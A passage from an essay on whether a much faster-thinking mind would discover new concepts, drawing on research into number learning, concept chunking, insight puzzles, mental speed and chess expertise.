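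Rule and Piantadosi describe how Fodor made the argument more extreme. In 1981 he added that hardly any word can be defined in terms of other words, so nearly every concept with its own word must be primitive. On this view the concept of a carburettor is innate, at least in the sense that experience only triggers it, and so are the concepts behind most of the 1.4 million entries in the English Wiktionary. Fodor wrote that he was not convinced himself. But in 2008 he went further and said that nobody can learn even the concept "green or triangular", because testing whether a word means that already requires thinking of things as green or triangular.

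Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared people for every future invention. This is a good reason to think the argument is flawed, but it doesn't show which premise is false.

Fodor allowed that a mind might *acquire* a concept without learning it, for example through surgery, a blow to the head, or an increase in working memory or processing speed. So even on his view, a faster mind might have thoughts that were out of reach before. But he considered practical limits on speed and memory unimportant for his theory, and framed his argument around a mind with unlimited time and memory.

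### How a child learns what "seven" means

The psychologist Susan Carey thinks the second premise is false. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), she argues that a learner can start with symbols they do not yet understand and give them meaning later. She calls this *Quinian bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and her main example is how children learn to count.

Babies have two ways of keeping track of quantity. One follows individual objects and stops at three or four. The other registers roughly how big a collection is, much as people judge loudness, and cannot tell ten from eleven. Language adds a third, because grammar distinguishes one thing from several, and in some languages also marks two or three. None of the three can represent exactly seven. Carey describes how children get there:

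1. Soon after their second birthday, American middle-class children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" and to point at objects as they do so. At first the words have an order and no other meaning, like "a, b, c, d".
2. The child works out what "one" means and takes all the other number words to mean something like "some". "Two" follows seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four". For each word, the child remembers a small set that other sets can be matched against, object by object.
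3. The child notices that these words are also the first four on the memorised list, and that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object.
4. The child guesses that this holds for the rest of the list. "Seven" now means the number of things you get by adding one to six things.

Children take a year and a half to two years to get from reciting the list of number words to understanding it. As evidence that the change at the end is sudden, Carey cites children's consistency across very different tasks. A child who understands only "one" and "two" when asked to hand over objects also understands only those words when estimating how many objects there are.

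If Carey is right, a faster mind could get through the last two steps sooner, since noticing a parallel and making a guess need no new observations. But children depend on adults for the first step, learning the list of number words, whereas a scientist with a new theory also has to make up the symbols. Some cultures have only a few number words, even though adults there have had decades to think. They may have had little use for exact large numbers, but their example suggests that more thinking does not automatically produce the list.

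### Two twins who count differently

Carey's critics accept that children go through something like these steps, but deny that the steps explain where the concept comes from. The philosopher Georges Rey argues in *Innate and Learned* (2014) that a child must already be able to express number concepts to understand the analogy. In his view, bootstrapping may make a concept *manifest*, meaning available for use in thought, but the child already had the power to express it.

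Carey (2014) answers that people can learn new primitives. In a passage that Rule and Piantadosi quote, she calls Rey's notion of possessing a concept "unproblematic, but empty", because in that sense everyone possesses from birth every concept they will ever use. The disagreement matters less for a sped-up mind than it seems to, because a thinker cannot use a concept that is not manifest, and Rey accepts that analogy may be able to make it manifest.

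Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, make a more specific objection. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite the number words up to "nine" and understand the first three. Both then guess that one more object always goes with the next word. Fran goes on to learn ordinary counting, but a "diabolic parent" teaches Jan to start again after nine. Jan therefore says "none" when shown ten biscuits, and "one" when shown eleven or twenty-one.

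Jan follows the rule as faithfully as Fran does, but her system has only ten numbers and goes round in a circle. So the rule cannot be enough to give a child the concept of the natural numbers, because it doesn't settle what the next word is once the memorised list runs out. Rips and colleagues list three conditions that would exclude systems like Jan's:

- The list has a first word, which never comes after another word.
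- No two words have the same next word.
- Every word on the list can be reached from the first by going on to the next.

These are essentially the axioms that the mathematician Richard Dedekind used to define the natural numbers. A child who had worked them out would already have the concept and would not need the bootstrap.

They are right about the infinite series, and Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, agrees with much of what they say, claiming only that simple counting represents a finite part of the natural numbers. Their objection does not affect the smaller step from "three" to "nine", where both twins have the same list and the next word is never in doubt. That step alone gives the twins exact numbers that neither their object tracking nor their rough sense of quantity could represent.

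### A program that learns to count

*Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) presents a computer program meant to show that a learner could make the step without knowing the answer in advance. The program receives number words paired with sets of objects. The words appear about as often as they do in recorded speech to young children, and some of the pairings are wrong.

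Its hypotheses are rules for choosing a word, and it builds them from fifteen primitives. These include testing whether a set has one, two or three objects, taking an object out of a set, moving to the next word on the list, and applying the whole rule again to another set. No primitive turns the meaning of one number word into the meaning of the next.

The program prefers rules that are short and fit the examples. After a few examples, the best rule is to say "one" for a single object and leave everything else undecided. With more examples it adds "two", and then "three". Then it switches to a different kind of rule:

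- If the set has one object, say "one".
- Otherwise, take an object out, find the word for what is left, and say the next word on the list.

To count three biscuits, the rule takes out one and then another. It assigns "one" to the last biscuit, then "two" and "three" to the two it took out. The same two lines work for every word on the list. After 200 examples, this rule was the most probable of about 11,000 hypotheses.

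When Piantadosi and colleagues gave the program examples from a system that starts again after "five", it learned that system, so nothing in the program forced it to learn ordinary numbers. With ordinary examples, it rejected circular systems because they take longer to state and fit the examples worse. Real children do sometimes arrive at a circular system. Piantadosi and colleagues repeat a report of a child who said that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then return to zero. They admit that their program does not explain how children learn that the list never repeats, which was one of the concerns Rips and colleagues had.

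The timing of the switch is less informative, because it depends on the penalty the researchers chose for recursive rules. With no penalty, the program switches soon after learning "one". With a very large penalty, it spends a long time knowing only the first four words.

The program also differs from Carey's account in what leads to the new idea. In her account, it is an analogy between the list and the first few sets, whereas in the program it is accumulated examples that the simpler rule cannot explain. A learner who only ever heard "one", "two" and "three" would never switch, because the simpler rule would cover everything they had heard. So if Carey is right, a child who thought a thousand times faster than normal might go from understanding "three" to understanding "seven" in an afternoon. If the program is a better guide, the child would have to wait for other people, talking at their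 usual speed, to say more number words.

### Five symbols at a time

Fodor could reply that the program was able to express the counting rule from the start, since the rule combines the program's primitives. This is true, but the program still had to find the rule before using it. Rule and Piantadosi's answer to Fodor centers on this difference between being able to express a rule and having found it. They agree that learning cannot increase what people can express in principle, because they think human minds are universal.

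They also reject Fodor's claim that concepts without definitions must be primitives. On a computer, the letter A is made of bits, not other letters. In the same way, the concept "dachshund" could be made of simpler computations that are not concepts and have no names. People could then build the concept out of parts and still be unable to define the word fully using other words.

Their main reply concerns minds with limited memory, the kind Fodor set aside. Their example is a mind that can combine only five symbols at a time. If it has ten primitives, it can form 111,110 sequences, and at one per second it would try them all in about 31 hours. A mind a million times faster would try the same sequences in a ninth of a second, but it could not form any others.

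Now suppose the mind names two groups of three primitives. It then has twelve symbols, which make 271,452 sequences of up to five symbols, some of which stand for as many as fifteen primitives. One chunk can contain up to five primitives, a chunk of such chunks up to 25, and a chunk in the next layer up to 125. More speed would not have added to the original 111,110 thoughts, but it lets the mind build these layers sooner.

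Naming a group of symbols helps only with thoughts that contain that group. There are a million possible sequences of six primitives, and the two new names make at most 8,000 of them reachable.

The mind also has to remember the names it gives to hypotheses. Rule and Piantadosi discuss an argument by Deigan that a mind which comes up with hypotheses at random cannot count on finding the same one again, so it does not reliably have a concept until it has labelled the hypothesis. A very fast thinker who stored nothing might come up with the same good idea many times and lose it each time.

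A faster mind might not form chunks at all. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that people break problems into parts because their computation is limited, and that with enough computation nobody would need intermediate goals. Computers have found how to solve a Rubik's cube from any position in at most 20 moves, but the solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves. They aim for intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and use memorised sequences that fit in a short booklet.

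Speed might therefore make a mind a little lazier about forming concepts. But speed lets a blind search look only a few steps further ahead, so a fast thinker would soon meet problems too long to solve by trying everything. A sped-up human would also still need chunks because their working memory would be as small as before.

### The same six examples in two orders

If people build complex concepts out of stored pieces, the concepts they can discover should depend on the pieces they already have. The psychologists Bonan Zhao, Neil Bramley and Christopher Lucas tested this prediction with a puzzle about "magic eggs". They first reported this effect in *Powering up causal generalization* (2022) and later published four experiments with a total of 570 people.

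On the screen, an egg with stripes and spots rolls into a stick made of segments, and the stick changes length. The hidden rule multiplies the number of segments by the number of stripes and then subtracts the number of spots. For half the people in the main comparison, stripes and spots swapped roles. Everyone saw three examples, wrote down their guess at the rule, and predicted the result for eight new pairs of eggs and sticks. Then they saw three more examples, with the first three still on the screen, and did the same again.

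One group began with three eggs that had only stripes, so they could discover that stripes multiply before dealing with spots. Another group saw the three harder examples first and the easy ones afterwards. By the end, both groups had the same six examples in front of them.

| | Easy examples first | Hard examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a complicated rule after three examples | 31.7% | 89% |
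| Stated the correct rule after all six | 37.8% | 6% |
| Correct predictions after all six | 44.7% | 22.6% |

Someone guessing at random would have got about 6 per cent of the predictions right. Among people who saw the easy examples first and noticed the multiplication, 79 per cent went on to find the whole rule. Some of them may have been better at puzzles, but that can't explain the difference between the groups, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

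A third group saw the easy examples first, then three that didn't show whether to subtract the spots before or after multiplying. The two possible rules were equally simple, and both fitted all six examples. About a quarter of this group gave the rule that uses "stripes multiply" as a ready-made piece, and only one person gave the other.

This could have been a habit from school, where children learn to multiply before they subtract. To test this, the researchers reversed the order of the two sets of examples for new participants. The share who gave the original rule fell from 25.4 to 8.7 per cent, so the order mattered. But only five people gave the alternative rule, which they should have preferred if they were only reusing what they had learned first. People also seem to prefer joining their pieces by addition or subtraction, whichever set they see first.

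The researchers compared several computer models with people's answers. The models that matched best stored useful combinations of concepts and reused them as if they were starting concepts. A model that searched from the same starting concepts but stored no combinations tended to find the correct rule from the six examples in either order, so it could not explain why the second group did so badly. Storing ideas lets people reach concepts they would otherwise miss because of limited memory, but it also makes what they learn depend on where they started.

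### Can more time free a mind from an early idea?

Half of the people who gave a complicated rule after the hard examples kept it or made it more complicated after seeing the easy ones. If they had thought faster, they might only have added complications sooner. But the experiments took about ten minutes and did not test what people would do with much more time. Everyone could scroll back to the earlier examples, and the best-fitting model included the assumption that some people had rethought them. The second group improved slightly, so a few people may have given up their complicated rules by rethinking those examples.

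In *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, Bramley, Zhao and colleagues argue that new ideas about the world necessarily come from making small changes to a person's current model or recombining its parts. If so, a thinker gets stuck when every small change makes the model worse, even though a very different model would be better.

More speed then frees a mind from a trap much more reliably when escaping takes a few simultaneous changes than when it takes many. Suppose there are a hundred possible changes at each step, and escaping takes three that help only in combination. Trying all million combinations at one an hour would take 114 years, and a mind a million times faster would need an hour. If escaping takes six changes, the faster mind would need 114 years too.

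Carey reports that half of the American students who take the SAT, a university entrance exam, do not understand fractions and decimals. These students have had years of lessons, but they learned early that numbers are for counting, and they interpret the lessons that way. A child who thinks this way cannot make sense of a number between zero and one. More years of thinking with the same concept might not help, because the concept works well for counting.

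Children also start out thinking that a single grain of rice weighs nothing, because they do not separate weight from how heavy something feels. A teacher can ask how fifty grains can then weigh something. The children already believe that fifty grains weigh something, so they learn no new fact, but they now face two beliefs that contradict each other. A thinker could find such a contradiction alone by happening to compare the two beliefs, and a faster thinker would make more comparisons in an hour. But noticing the contradiction is only a start. In the lessons Carey describes, children also weigh things that seem weightless, such as a fingerprint, and use diagrams of dots in boxes to tell weight from density.

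Some minds cannot revise what they learned first. The indigo bunting, a migratory bird, learns from the night sky which way is north. If researchers raise one in a planetarium with the wrong stars, it can stay disoriented for life. Rule and Piantadosi doubt that the bird learns a concept, since it may only be filling in a detail of an inborn system. But the case shows that a mind can learn something and be unable to correct it later, and thinking faster would not help such a mind.

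A mind that kept thinking for thousands of years would also have to discard concepts. It would collect many useless ones, and each would slow its searches, as the DreamCoder calculations showed. The models of the egg experiments cannot forget, and the researchers mention that a model of lifelong learning would need to.

Whether a faster mind would also develop a better framework depends on how well it can store, revise and discard concepts. People can do all three, which supports the view that a sped-up human's framework would grow, but their willingness to do so may change with age. Griffiths points out that exploring is worth more to someone who has longer to use the results, so we should expect people to explore less as they get older. A sped-up human with a thousand subjective years ahead would therefore have good reason to keep exploring for centuries. But if the decline in exploration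 is part of how the brain develops, it would speed up with everything else, and that person would settle into fixed ideas after a few subjective decades.

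## When people are stuck on a problem, do they lack time or the right representation?

Some people think a little faster than others, and psychologists have asked for over a century whether that makes them more intelligent. They have also watched people get stuck on puzzles and recorded what helped. These studies show what people do with extra time and what they miss when they have plenty, though none of them involved anyone who thought a thousand times faster than normal.

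### Quick reactions and high scores

*Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* defines mental speed tests as those whose tasks anyone could do given enough time. For example, a person might press whichever of several buttons has just lit up. In an inspection-time test, two lines flash for a fraction of a second and the person says which was longer. The score is the shortest flash at which they are reliably right.

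People who do well on tests of mental speed also tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed fifty years of research on this link, covering 172 studies and 53,542 participants. Ritchie, Tucker-Drob and Deary (2014), in *A strong link between speed of visual discrimination and cognitive ageing*, found a correlation of 0.46 between inspection time and intelligence in 628 people in their seventies, which means that either measure accounts for about 21 per cent of the variation in the other. Some of this may be due to ageing, which can both slow people down and lower their scores. According to *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, a review of the field, a single simple task typically shares only about 10 per cent of its variation with an intelligence test, but the link is stronger when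 several tasks are combined.

The usual explanation compares people to computers. According to *Binet's Error*, researchers supposed that everyone uses essentially the same program for these simple tasks, and that people with faster processors finish sooner. A faster processor would then help with everything else they do. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* attributes such a view to the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who proposed that speed in elementary mental processes contributes to general intelligence.

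If he was right, training people to react faster should also make them better at other things. But Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) point out in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* that such training doesn't improve performance on tasks people haven't practised. Speed and intelligence may both depend on something else, such as how healthy a person's brain is.

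Working memory may also explain part of the link. Some psychologists argue that people have to process new items and rehearse old ones in the same limited time, so faster people can keep more in mind before the old items fade. Speeding up a whole mind would not give it this advantage, because its memories would also fade sooner. What psychologists measure as mental speed may therefore partly be what Bostrom would call a difference in quality.

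### Slower on the hard questions

Schirner and his colleagues analysed the scores of 1,176 young adults on a test with 24 puzzles and no time limit. Each puzzle shows a pattern with a piece missing, and the person has to work out the rules to choose the right piece. The puzzles progress from very easy to very hard.

People with higher intelligence scores gave correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles, but more slowly on the other sixteen. The test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers reach more of the hard puzzles. This can't explain their slower times, because Schirner and colleagues compared times on each puzzle separately. Another possible explanation is that some of the low scorers' correct answers to hard puzzles were lucky guesses, which take little time.

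The researchers also built computer models of 650 of the participants' brains. When activity in different areas was more synchronised, the decision-making circuits took longer and made fewer mistakes, whereas with less synchrony they decided too early. This could matter for hard puzzles, because a person has to solve one part, remember the result, and hold off deciding until the other parts are done.

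The high scorers took longer over the hard puzzles but were faster on the simple speed tests, so they were probably going through more steps, not thinking more slowly. That makes the study poor evidence against the value of speed, since a faster mind could do those extra steps in less time. But the low scorers could have taken longer too, and didn't. Some of them presumably thought they had the answer, while others had run out of ideas and needed another way of looking at the puzzle.

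*Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* argues that the ability to solve new problems comes from representing how things relate to one another. Penn and colleagues proposed a similar ability as what separates people from apes. If both are right, differences between people and differences between species may have something in common, although every healthy adult can represent relations to some extent.

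### Thirty-one dominoes

The philosopher Max Black published a puzzle in 1946 that shows how a longer search can fail. A chessboard has 64 squares, and a domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 32 dominoes can cover the board. If two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62?

Most people start by placing dominoes, either on paper or in their heads. They get close, with one domino left over and two separate squares still empty, and then they try another arrangement. In fact there is no solution, and a short argument proves it:

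1. Neighbouring squares on a chessboard have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one white square.
2. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 black squares and 31 white squares.
3. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

In 1990, Craig Kaplan and the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon studied how people solve this puzzle. One graduate student in chemical engineering worked on it for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. If he had thought a thousand times faster, he would have reached the same point in about 65 seconds, still without a solution.

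He was searching a very large number of arrangements. Kaplan and Simon wrote a program that tried dominoes systematically, and it needed 758,148 placements to rule out every way of covering the board. A person placing one domino a second would need almost nine days without a break, and a mind a million times faster would finish in under a second. So enough speed makes up for not noticing the colours, at least on a board of this size. On larger boards the number of arrangements grows exponentially, while the argument from colours stays the same length. Resolution, the simple proof method that needs exponentially many steps to prove the pigeonhole principle, also needs exponentially many to prove that the dominoes won't fit.

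Kaplan and Simon then tested whether drawing attention to the colours helps. One group got a blank grid and another a coloured one. A third group's grid had the words "black" and "pink" on its squares, and a fourth's had "bread" and "butter". The bread-and-butter group generally solved the puzzle soonest, and the blank-grid group took longest. According to *Insight into the ten-penny problem*, this result shows that making the crucial features of a problem more noticeable raises the solution rate.

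None of the labels told people anything they couldn't have worked out from a blank grid. A chessboard's colours are familiar and normally have nothing to do with how many squares it has. The words "bread" and "butter" are odd on a grid, so people are more likely to ask why they are there, and the two words obviously go together.

Failed attempts also contain a clue. Whenever thirty dominoes fit on the board, the two squares left over have the same colour. Kaplan and Simon found that looking for what stays the same across attempts was especially useful. A faster mind would accumulate failures faster, but even thousands of them wouldn't help if it recorded only where the empty squares were and not their colour.

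The mathematician Shmuel Winograd found another proof, which counts upright dominoes and doesn't use colour. The top row has seven squares. Dominoes lying flat cover an even number of them, so an odd number of upright dominoes must stick out into the second row. They leave an odd number of that row's eight squares uncovered, so again an odd number must stick out into the third row, and so on. These seven odd numbers add up to an odd total of upright dominoes. The same argument applied to the columns gives an odd total of flat ones. The two totals add up to an even number, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes. The puzzle therefore has more than one good representation, and a mind that never thinks of colour could still solve it.

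Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *When the solution is on the doorstep*, gave the puzzle to chess players and non-players. The chess players did better, but they felt less of the sudden "aha!" that often comes with a solution. They did no better than the others on a puzzle about eight coins, where chess knowledge doesn't help. If they had just been cleverer or quicker, they should have had an advantage on both puzzles. More likely, chess players think about the colours of squares all the time, so the right idea was already familiar to them.

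The same idea solves a different-looking puzzle from a collection of brainteasers in Batchelder and Alexander's *Insight Problem Solving* (2012). A worm starts at a corner of a cheese made of 27 small cubes, arranged three by three by three. It eats one cube after another, always moving to a cube that shares a face with the last. Can it eat all 27 and finish with the one in the middle? If the cubes are coloured black and white so that cubes sharing a face differ, the corners are one colour and the middle cube is the other. The worm alternates between the colours, so its 27th cube has the same colour as its first and can't be the middle one. Someone who had solved the domino puzzle by ruling out every arrangement would have to start again on this one.

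### Summing the series

Batchelder and Alexander also include a puzzle that can be solved by a longer method. Two trains 100 miles apart travel towards each other at 50 miles an hour. A fly leaves one train at 100 miles an hour and flies back and forth between them until the trains crash. How far does it fly?

One way to find how far the fly travels is to add up the stages. The fly covers 66⅔ miles before it first turns round, then 22²⁄₉, and each stage after that is a third as long as the one before. The infinite series adds up to 100 miles. The other way is to notice that the trains crash after an hour, and the fly covers 100 miles in that time.

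In a well-known story, somebody asked the mathematician John von Neumann a version of this puzzle, and he answered at once. The other person said he must have seen the trick, and von Neumann replied that he had summed the series. Whether or not it happened, the story describes a mind fast enough not to need the better representation. But von Neumann also had to know how to sum an infinite series. A person who added the stages one by one would get closer to 100 without ever reaching it, and would still need to see what number the sum was approaching.

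### Four lines and nine dots

The nine-dot problem is probably the best-known insight puzzle. Nine dots form a three-by-three square, and the task is to join them all with four straight lines without lifting the pencil. Most people who haven't seen it before fail, usually because they keep their lines inside the square.

The solution starts at the top left. The first line runs through the top row and continues past it by the distance between two dots. The second goes diagonally down and to the left, through the middle dot of the right-hand column and the middle dot of the bottom row, ending below the left-hand column. The third goes straight up that column to the starting point, and the fourth goes diagonally through the centre to the bottom right.

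In 1981, Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people that they would have to draw outside the square to solve the puzzle, and most of them still failed. This suggests that the traditional explanation, that people unknowingly assume they have to stay inside the square, does not account for all of the difficulty. The hint removes that assumption but still leaves people with a great many places to draw.

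James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle later built a computer model in which people choose each line to cross off as many dots as possible. If the lines stay inside the square, the first can cross off three dots, the next two can cross off two each, and the last only one, which makes eight of the nine dots. People therefore seem to be doing well until the final line, and they have little reason to try anything else unless they look several lines ahead. This suggests that speed or extra working memory could help, since someone who looked further ahead would find out sooner that their approach was failing.

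Batchelder and Alexander set a harder version of the nine-dot problem that allows only three lines. It can be solved if the dots have some width, because long, slightly slanted lines can then pass through three dots each without going through their centres. Someone who thinks of dots as points with no size can't solve it, however many lines they try outside the square.

### One matchstick

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson developed a theory of why people get stuck on problems they are able to solve. In his view, a person's first impression of a problem brings to mind whatever knowledge seems relevant, which limits the solutions they consider. If none of those works, they reach an *impasse* and have no idea what to do next. They get past it when they change how they represent the problem, which brings other knowledge to mind. If the solution is then short, they carry it out quickly.

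*Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) describes two ways a person's representation of a problem can change. In *constraint relaxation*, the person drops an assumption about what counts as a solution. Someone locked out of a burning room may stop looking for the key and start looking for an axe. In *chunk decomposition*, the person breaks a familiar unit into its parts. A chunk is *loose* if its parts mean something on their own, as the V and the two Is in the Roman numeral VII do, and *tight* if they don't, as with the two strokes of an X.

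They tested this with false sums in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which people had to make true by moving a single stick. To solve VI = VII + I, for example, a person moves one stick from the VII to the VI, which gives VII = VI + I. The solver has to give up the usual rule that numbers in a sum don't change, but only has to take apart loose chunks.

Harder puzzles require people to change a plus or minus sign. The hardest, III = III + III, also requires them to give up the idea that a sum has to calculate something. Turning the upright stick of the plus sign on its side gives III = III = III. In another kind of puzzle, people change only a number, but they have to take a tight chunk apart to do it. For example, sliding one stick in XI = III + III turns the X into a V.

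Twenty students at the University of Hamburg tried six such puzzles, with five minutes for each, and then six more of the same kinds. If they ran out of time, the experimenters told them the answer. The table shows the median times, counting each failure as 300 seconds.

| Example | Solution | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | 155 seconds | 38 seconds |
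| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | 140 seconds | 42 seconds |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | 300 seconds | 10 seconds |

The order of difficulty was as the theory predicted. At every minute up to the time limit, the most people had solved the easiest kind of puzzle, fewer had solved the kind with a changed sign, and the fewest had solved the hardest kind. Fifteen of the twenty people solved the puzzle with the X in the first set and eighteen solved its counterpart in the second, although that difference could be due to chance.

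A lack of time does not easily explain these results. The puzzle III = III + III has thirteen matchsticks. If each could go to twenty other places, there would be 260 moves to try, and a person who tried one a second would finish with time to spare. About half the students failed because they never considered the right move. In the second set, the hardest kind of puzzle became the quickest to solve, although the students' brains were no faster than before.

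Knoblich and colleagues repeated the first part of the experiment with 38 people in Munich and different puzzles. A quarter of them solved the hardest kind within 30 seconds, but about half still hadn't solved it after five minutes. If everyone had the same steady chance of solving it, a quarter of those still stuck would succeed in each half-minute, and only about 6 per cent would be stuck after five minutes. So either people differ a good deal in how they first see the puzzle, or those who miss the answer at first become less likely to find it. In both cases, people who are still stuck solve the puzzle at a lower rate in the second half of the five minutes than in the first.

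The improvement between the two sets is weaker evidence about finding insights, since many of the students hadn't found the first one themselves. They understood it when they heard it and then reused it. According to Batchelder, who has given brainteasers like these to more than 2,000 students, people who fail to solve an insight problem usually understand the solution very quickly once they see it, and are often surprised at how simple it is.

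### Searching for another way to see it

Kaplan and Simon thought insight needed no special explanation. On this view, which psychologists call the "nothing special" view, insight problems differ from other problems only in that the space to search is huge or badly defined. People search for a representation much as they search for a move, and hints work by directing that search.

In *AHA!* (1988), Kaplan described a computer model that produced insights without any mechanism designed for that purpose. It worked on Karl Duncker's problem, in which people have to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle in it. In Duncker's experiment, everyone solved the problem when the tacks were beside the box, but only 43 per cent did when the tacks were inside it. People who see a box full of tacks think of it as a container,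 not as a shelf.

Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg later used a picture of the full box. When the picture had a label for every object, including the box, everybody solved the problem, and 95 per cent used the box in their first solution. With no labels, 85 per cent solved it, and 65 per cent used the box in their first solution. When the only label was "tacks", pointing at the box, the figures were 77 and 54 per cent.

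Kaplan's model consists of connected units that stand for objects, their possible uses and ways of combining them. Activity spreads between the units until one combination is stronger than the rest, and the model then tries that idea. If the idea fails, the model suppresses it and another takes its place. Kaplan counted the model as successful once it produced the idea of tacking up the box or supporting the candle with it. With every object labelled, the model succeeded with its fourth idea. With no labels, its eighth idea was the first to use the box, by setting fire to it, and its tenth succeeded. With only the tacks labelled, it produced eleven ideas. The last two used the box, but only to hold the matches, and the model then stopped because no idea was active enough.

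A faster computer would have run through those eleven ideas sooner and stopped in the same place. So even if insight is only a kind of search, speed alone may not be enough, because the search has to include the right idea. Kaplan's model is very simple, though, and had no other options, whereas a person who is stuck can go for a walk, ask a friend or pick up the box.

Tests of the two theories haven't settled the matter. *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight* used people's eye movements to compare them on a new problem. The results gave some support to both, but representation change predicted performance better. *Insight and Search in Katona’s Five-Square Problem* gave 168 people a puzzle about rearranging squares. Neither hints that narrowed the search nor hints that encouraged people to change their representation had much effect on their own. The paper proposes a model in which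 a person's representation determines which moves they consider, and they search among those moves.

Ohlsson's theory and Kaplan and Simon's theory both suggest that a sped-up human would have more insights per hour than an ordinary one, so the disagreement between them matters less here than it does to psychologists. On Ohlsson's theory, repeated failure can lead people to drop an assumption without deliberately choosing to. A faster mind would fail more often in an hour, so it should also change its representations sooner. On Kaplan and Simon's theory, a faster mind would search through possible representations sooner. The theories differ on how the mind gets from one representation to the next, and neither gives a reason to think that it will always get to the right one.

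### What experts notice

Experts know more than beginners and also see problems differently, so studying them can shed light on concepts that take years to acquire. In 1981, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had taken a single mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates grouped problems by the objects in them, such as springs or blocks on a slope. The doctoral students grouped them by the physical law needed to solve them, so a spring problem could go with a slope problem if both depended on the conservation of energy.

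The doctoral students took longer over the sorting, so they weren't just doing the undergraduates' task more quickly. An undergraduate who thought a thousand times faster might have produced the same groups as before, only sooner. But the study compares people at two stages of the same education, and the doctoral students' concepts had changed through time, teaching and a great deal of practice.

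Chess can be used to compare the effects of time and representation, because players both recognise positions and work out what will happen next. According to *Modelling Recognition in Human Puzzle Solving* (2023), researchers typically believe that grandmasters differ from amateurs mainly in how well they read a position, much less in how many moves they plan ahead. The idea goes back to the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot. If it is right, a grandmaster with very little time should still play far better than an amateur with plenty.

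In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst tested how much time matters to grandmasters. They used a chess program to find the blunders that 23 grandmasters had made in hundreds of slow and rapid games. The players made about five blunders per thousand moves in slow games and nearly seven in rapid ones, where they had only a fraction of the time. The blunders in rapid games were also larger. Chabris and Hearst concluded that planning ahead matters more than traditionally thought.

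Extra time did help the players, but having several times as long removed only about a quarter of their blunders, and they played even the rapid games at a level that no ordinary player reaches. The comparison may understate the benefit of time because it counts only blunders, and extra time may also help players find good plans.

Expertise can also hide a better solution. Scientific American describes experiments in which master chess players saw a position with two ways to win, a famous five-move sequence and a less familiar three-move one. Although they were looking for the fastest win, players who had noticed the famous sequence had great difficulty seeing the shorter one. When the experimenters moved one piece so that the famous sequence no longer worked, players found the three-move win. They had enough knowledge and time to find it in the original position too, but they kept looking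 at the wrong part of the board because of their first idea.

### Three and a half days in five minutes

The quickest healthy adults react perhaps two or three times as fast as the slowest. Bostrom considers minds that run thousands or millions of times faster than ours, so the correlations between speed and intelligence come from a tiny part of the range he is concerned with. Nobody can tell from them whether the benefits of speed would continue, level off or turn into something else at such speeds.

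The insight experiments have a similar problem with time. A person who thought a thousand times faster than the students in Hamburg would have had the equivalent of almost three and a half days to think during the five minutes allowed for each puzzle. Nobody has kept people at a matchstick puzzle for that long, but most would probably solve it if they had that much time. A puzzle that stops half the people in a laboratory may therefore not stop a sped-up mind. The chemical engineer's 18 hours are the closest thing to a test of whether this holds for harder puzzles.

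These puzzles are also easier than the cases that matter most, because people already know everything they need to solve them, which Batchelder and Alexander list as another typical feature of insight problems. Everyone who fails at III = III + III knows what an equals sign is and that three equals three. The experiments show that people can fail to apply concepts they already have, but they can't show how long people would take to invent a concept they had never come across, such as zero or the conservation of energy.

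A further difficulty is that people often solve a problem after they stop working on it, which psychologists call *incubation*. Nobody is sure why it works. If a break helps because the wrong idea fades from memory, a sped-up mind would benefit just as much, and sooner. But some psychologists, as Ormerod and Ross explain, think people find clues in their surroundings. A person stuck on the chessboard puzzle might walk past a tiled floor and think about colours. A mind running a thousand times faster would have to wait a thousand times as long, by its own clock, to reach the floor.

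## Were the great scientific discoveries held up by lack of time or lack of concepts?

Unlike people working on laboratory puzzles, scientists have spent decades or centuries on some problems, and solved them only after somebody introduced a concept that nobody had at the start. History is our longest record of what human minds do with more time, but it is messy because instruments, mathematics and the number of researchers also changed.

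### One concept for heat and temperature

The Accademia del Cimento was a group of experimenters who met in Florence from 1657 to 1667. Heat and cold were among their main subjects, and they had good thermometers. *Earliest instrumental temperature record recovered in Italy* (Pratt, 2012) describes the Little Florentine Thermometer as the first modern one, because it was sealed against changes in air pressure and had its scale fixed to the glass. *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento* (Museo Galileo) reports that the fifty-degree model read 13.5 degrees in melting ice and about 40 in the summer sun. The experimenters also had plenty of readings, because the Medici, who ruled Florence, had a network of observers recording temperatures.

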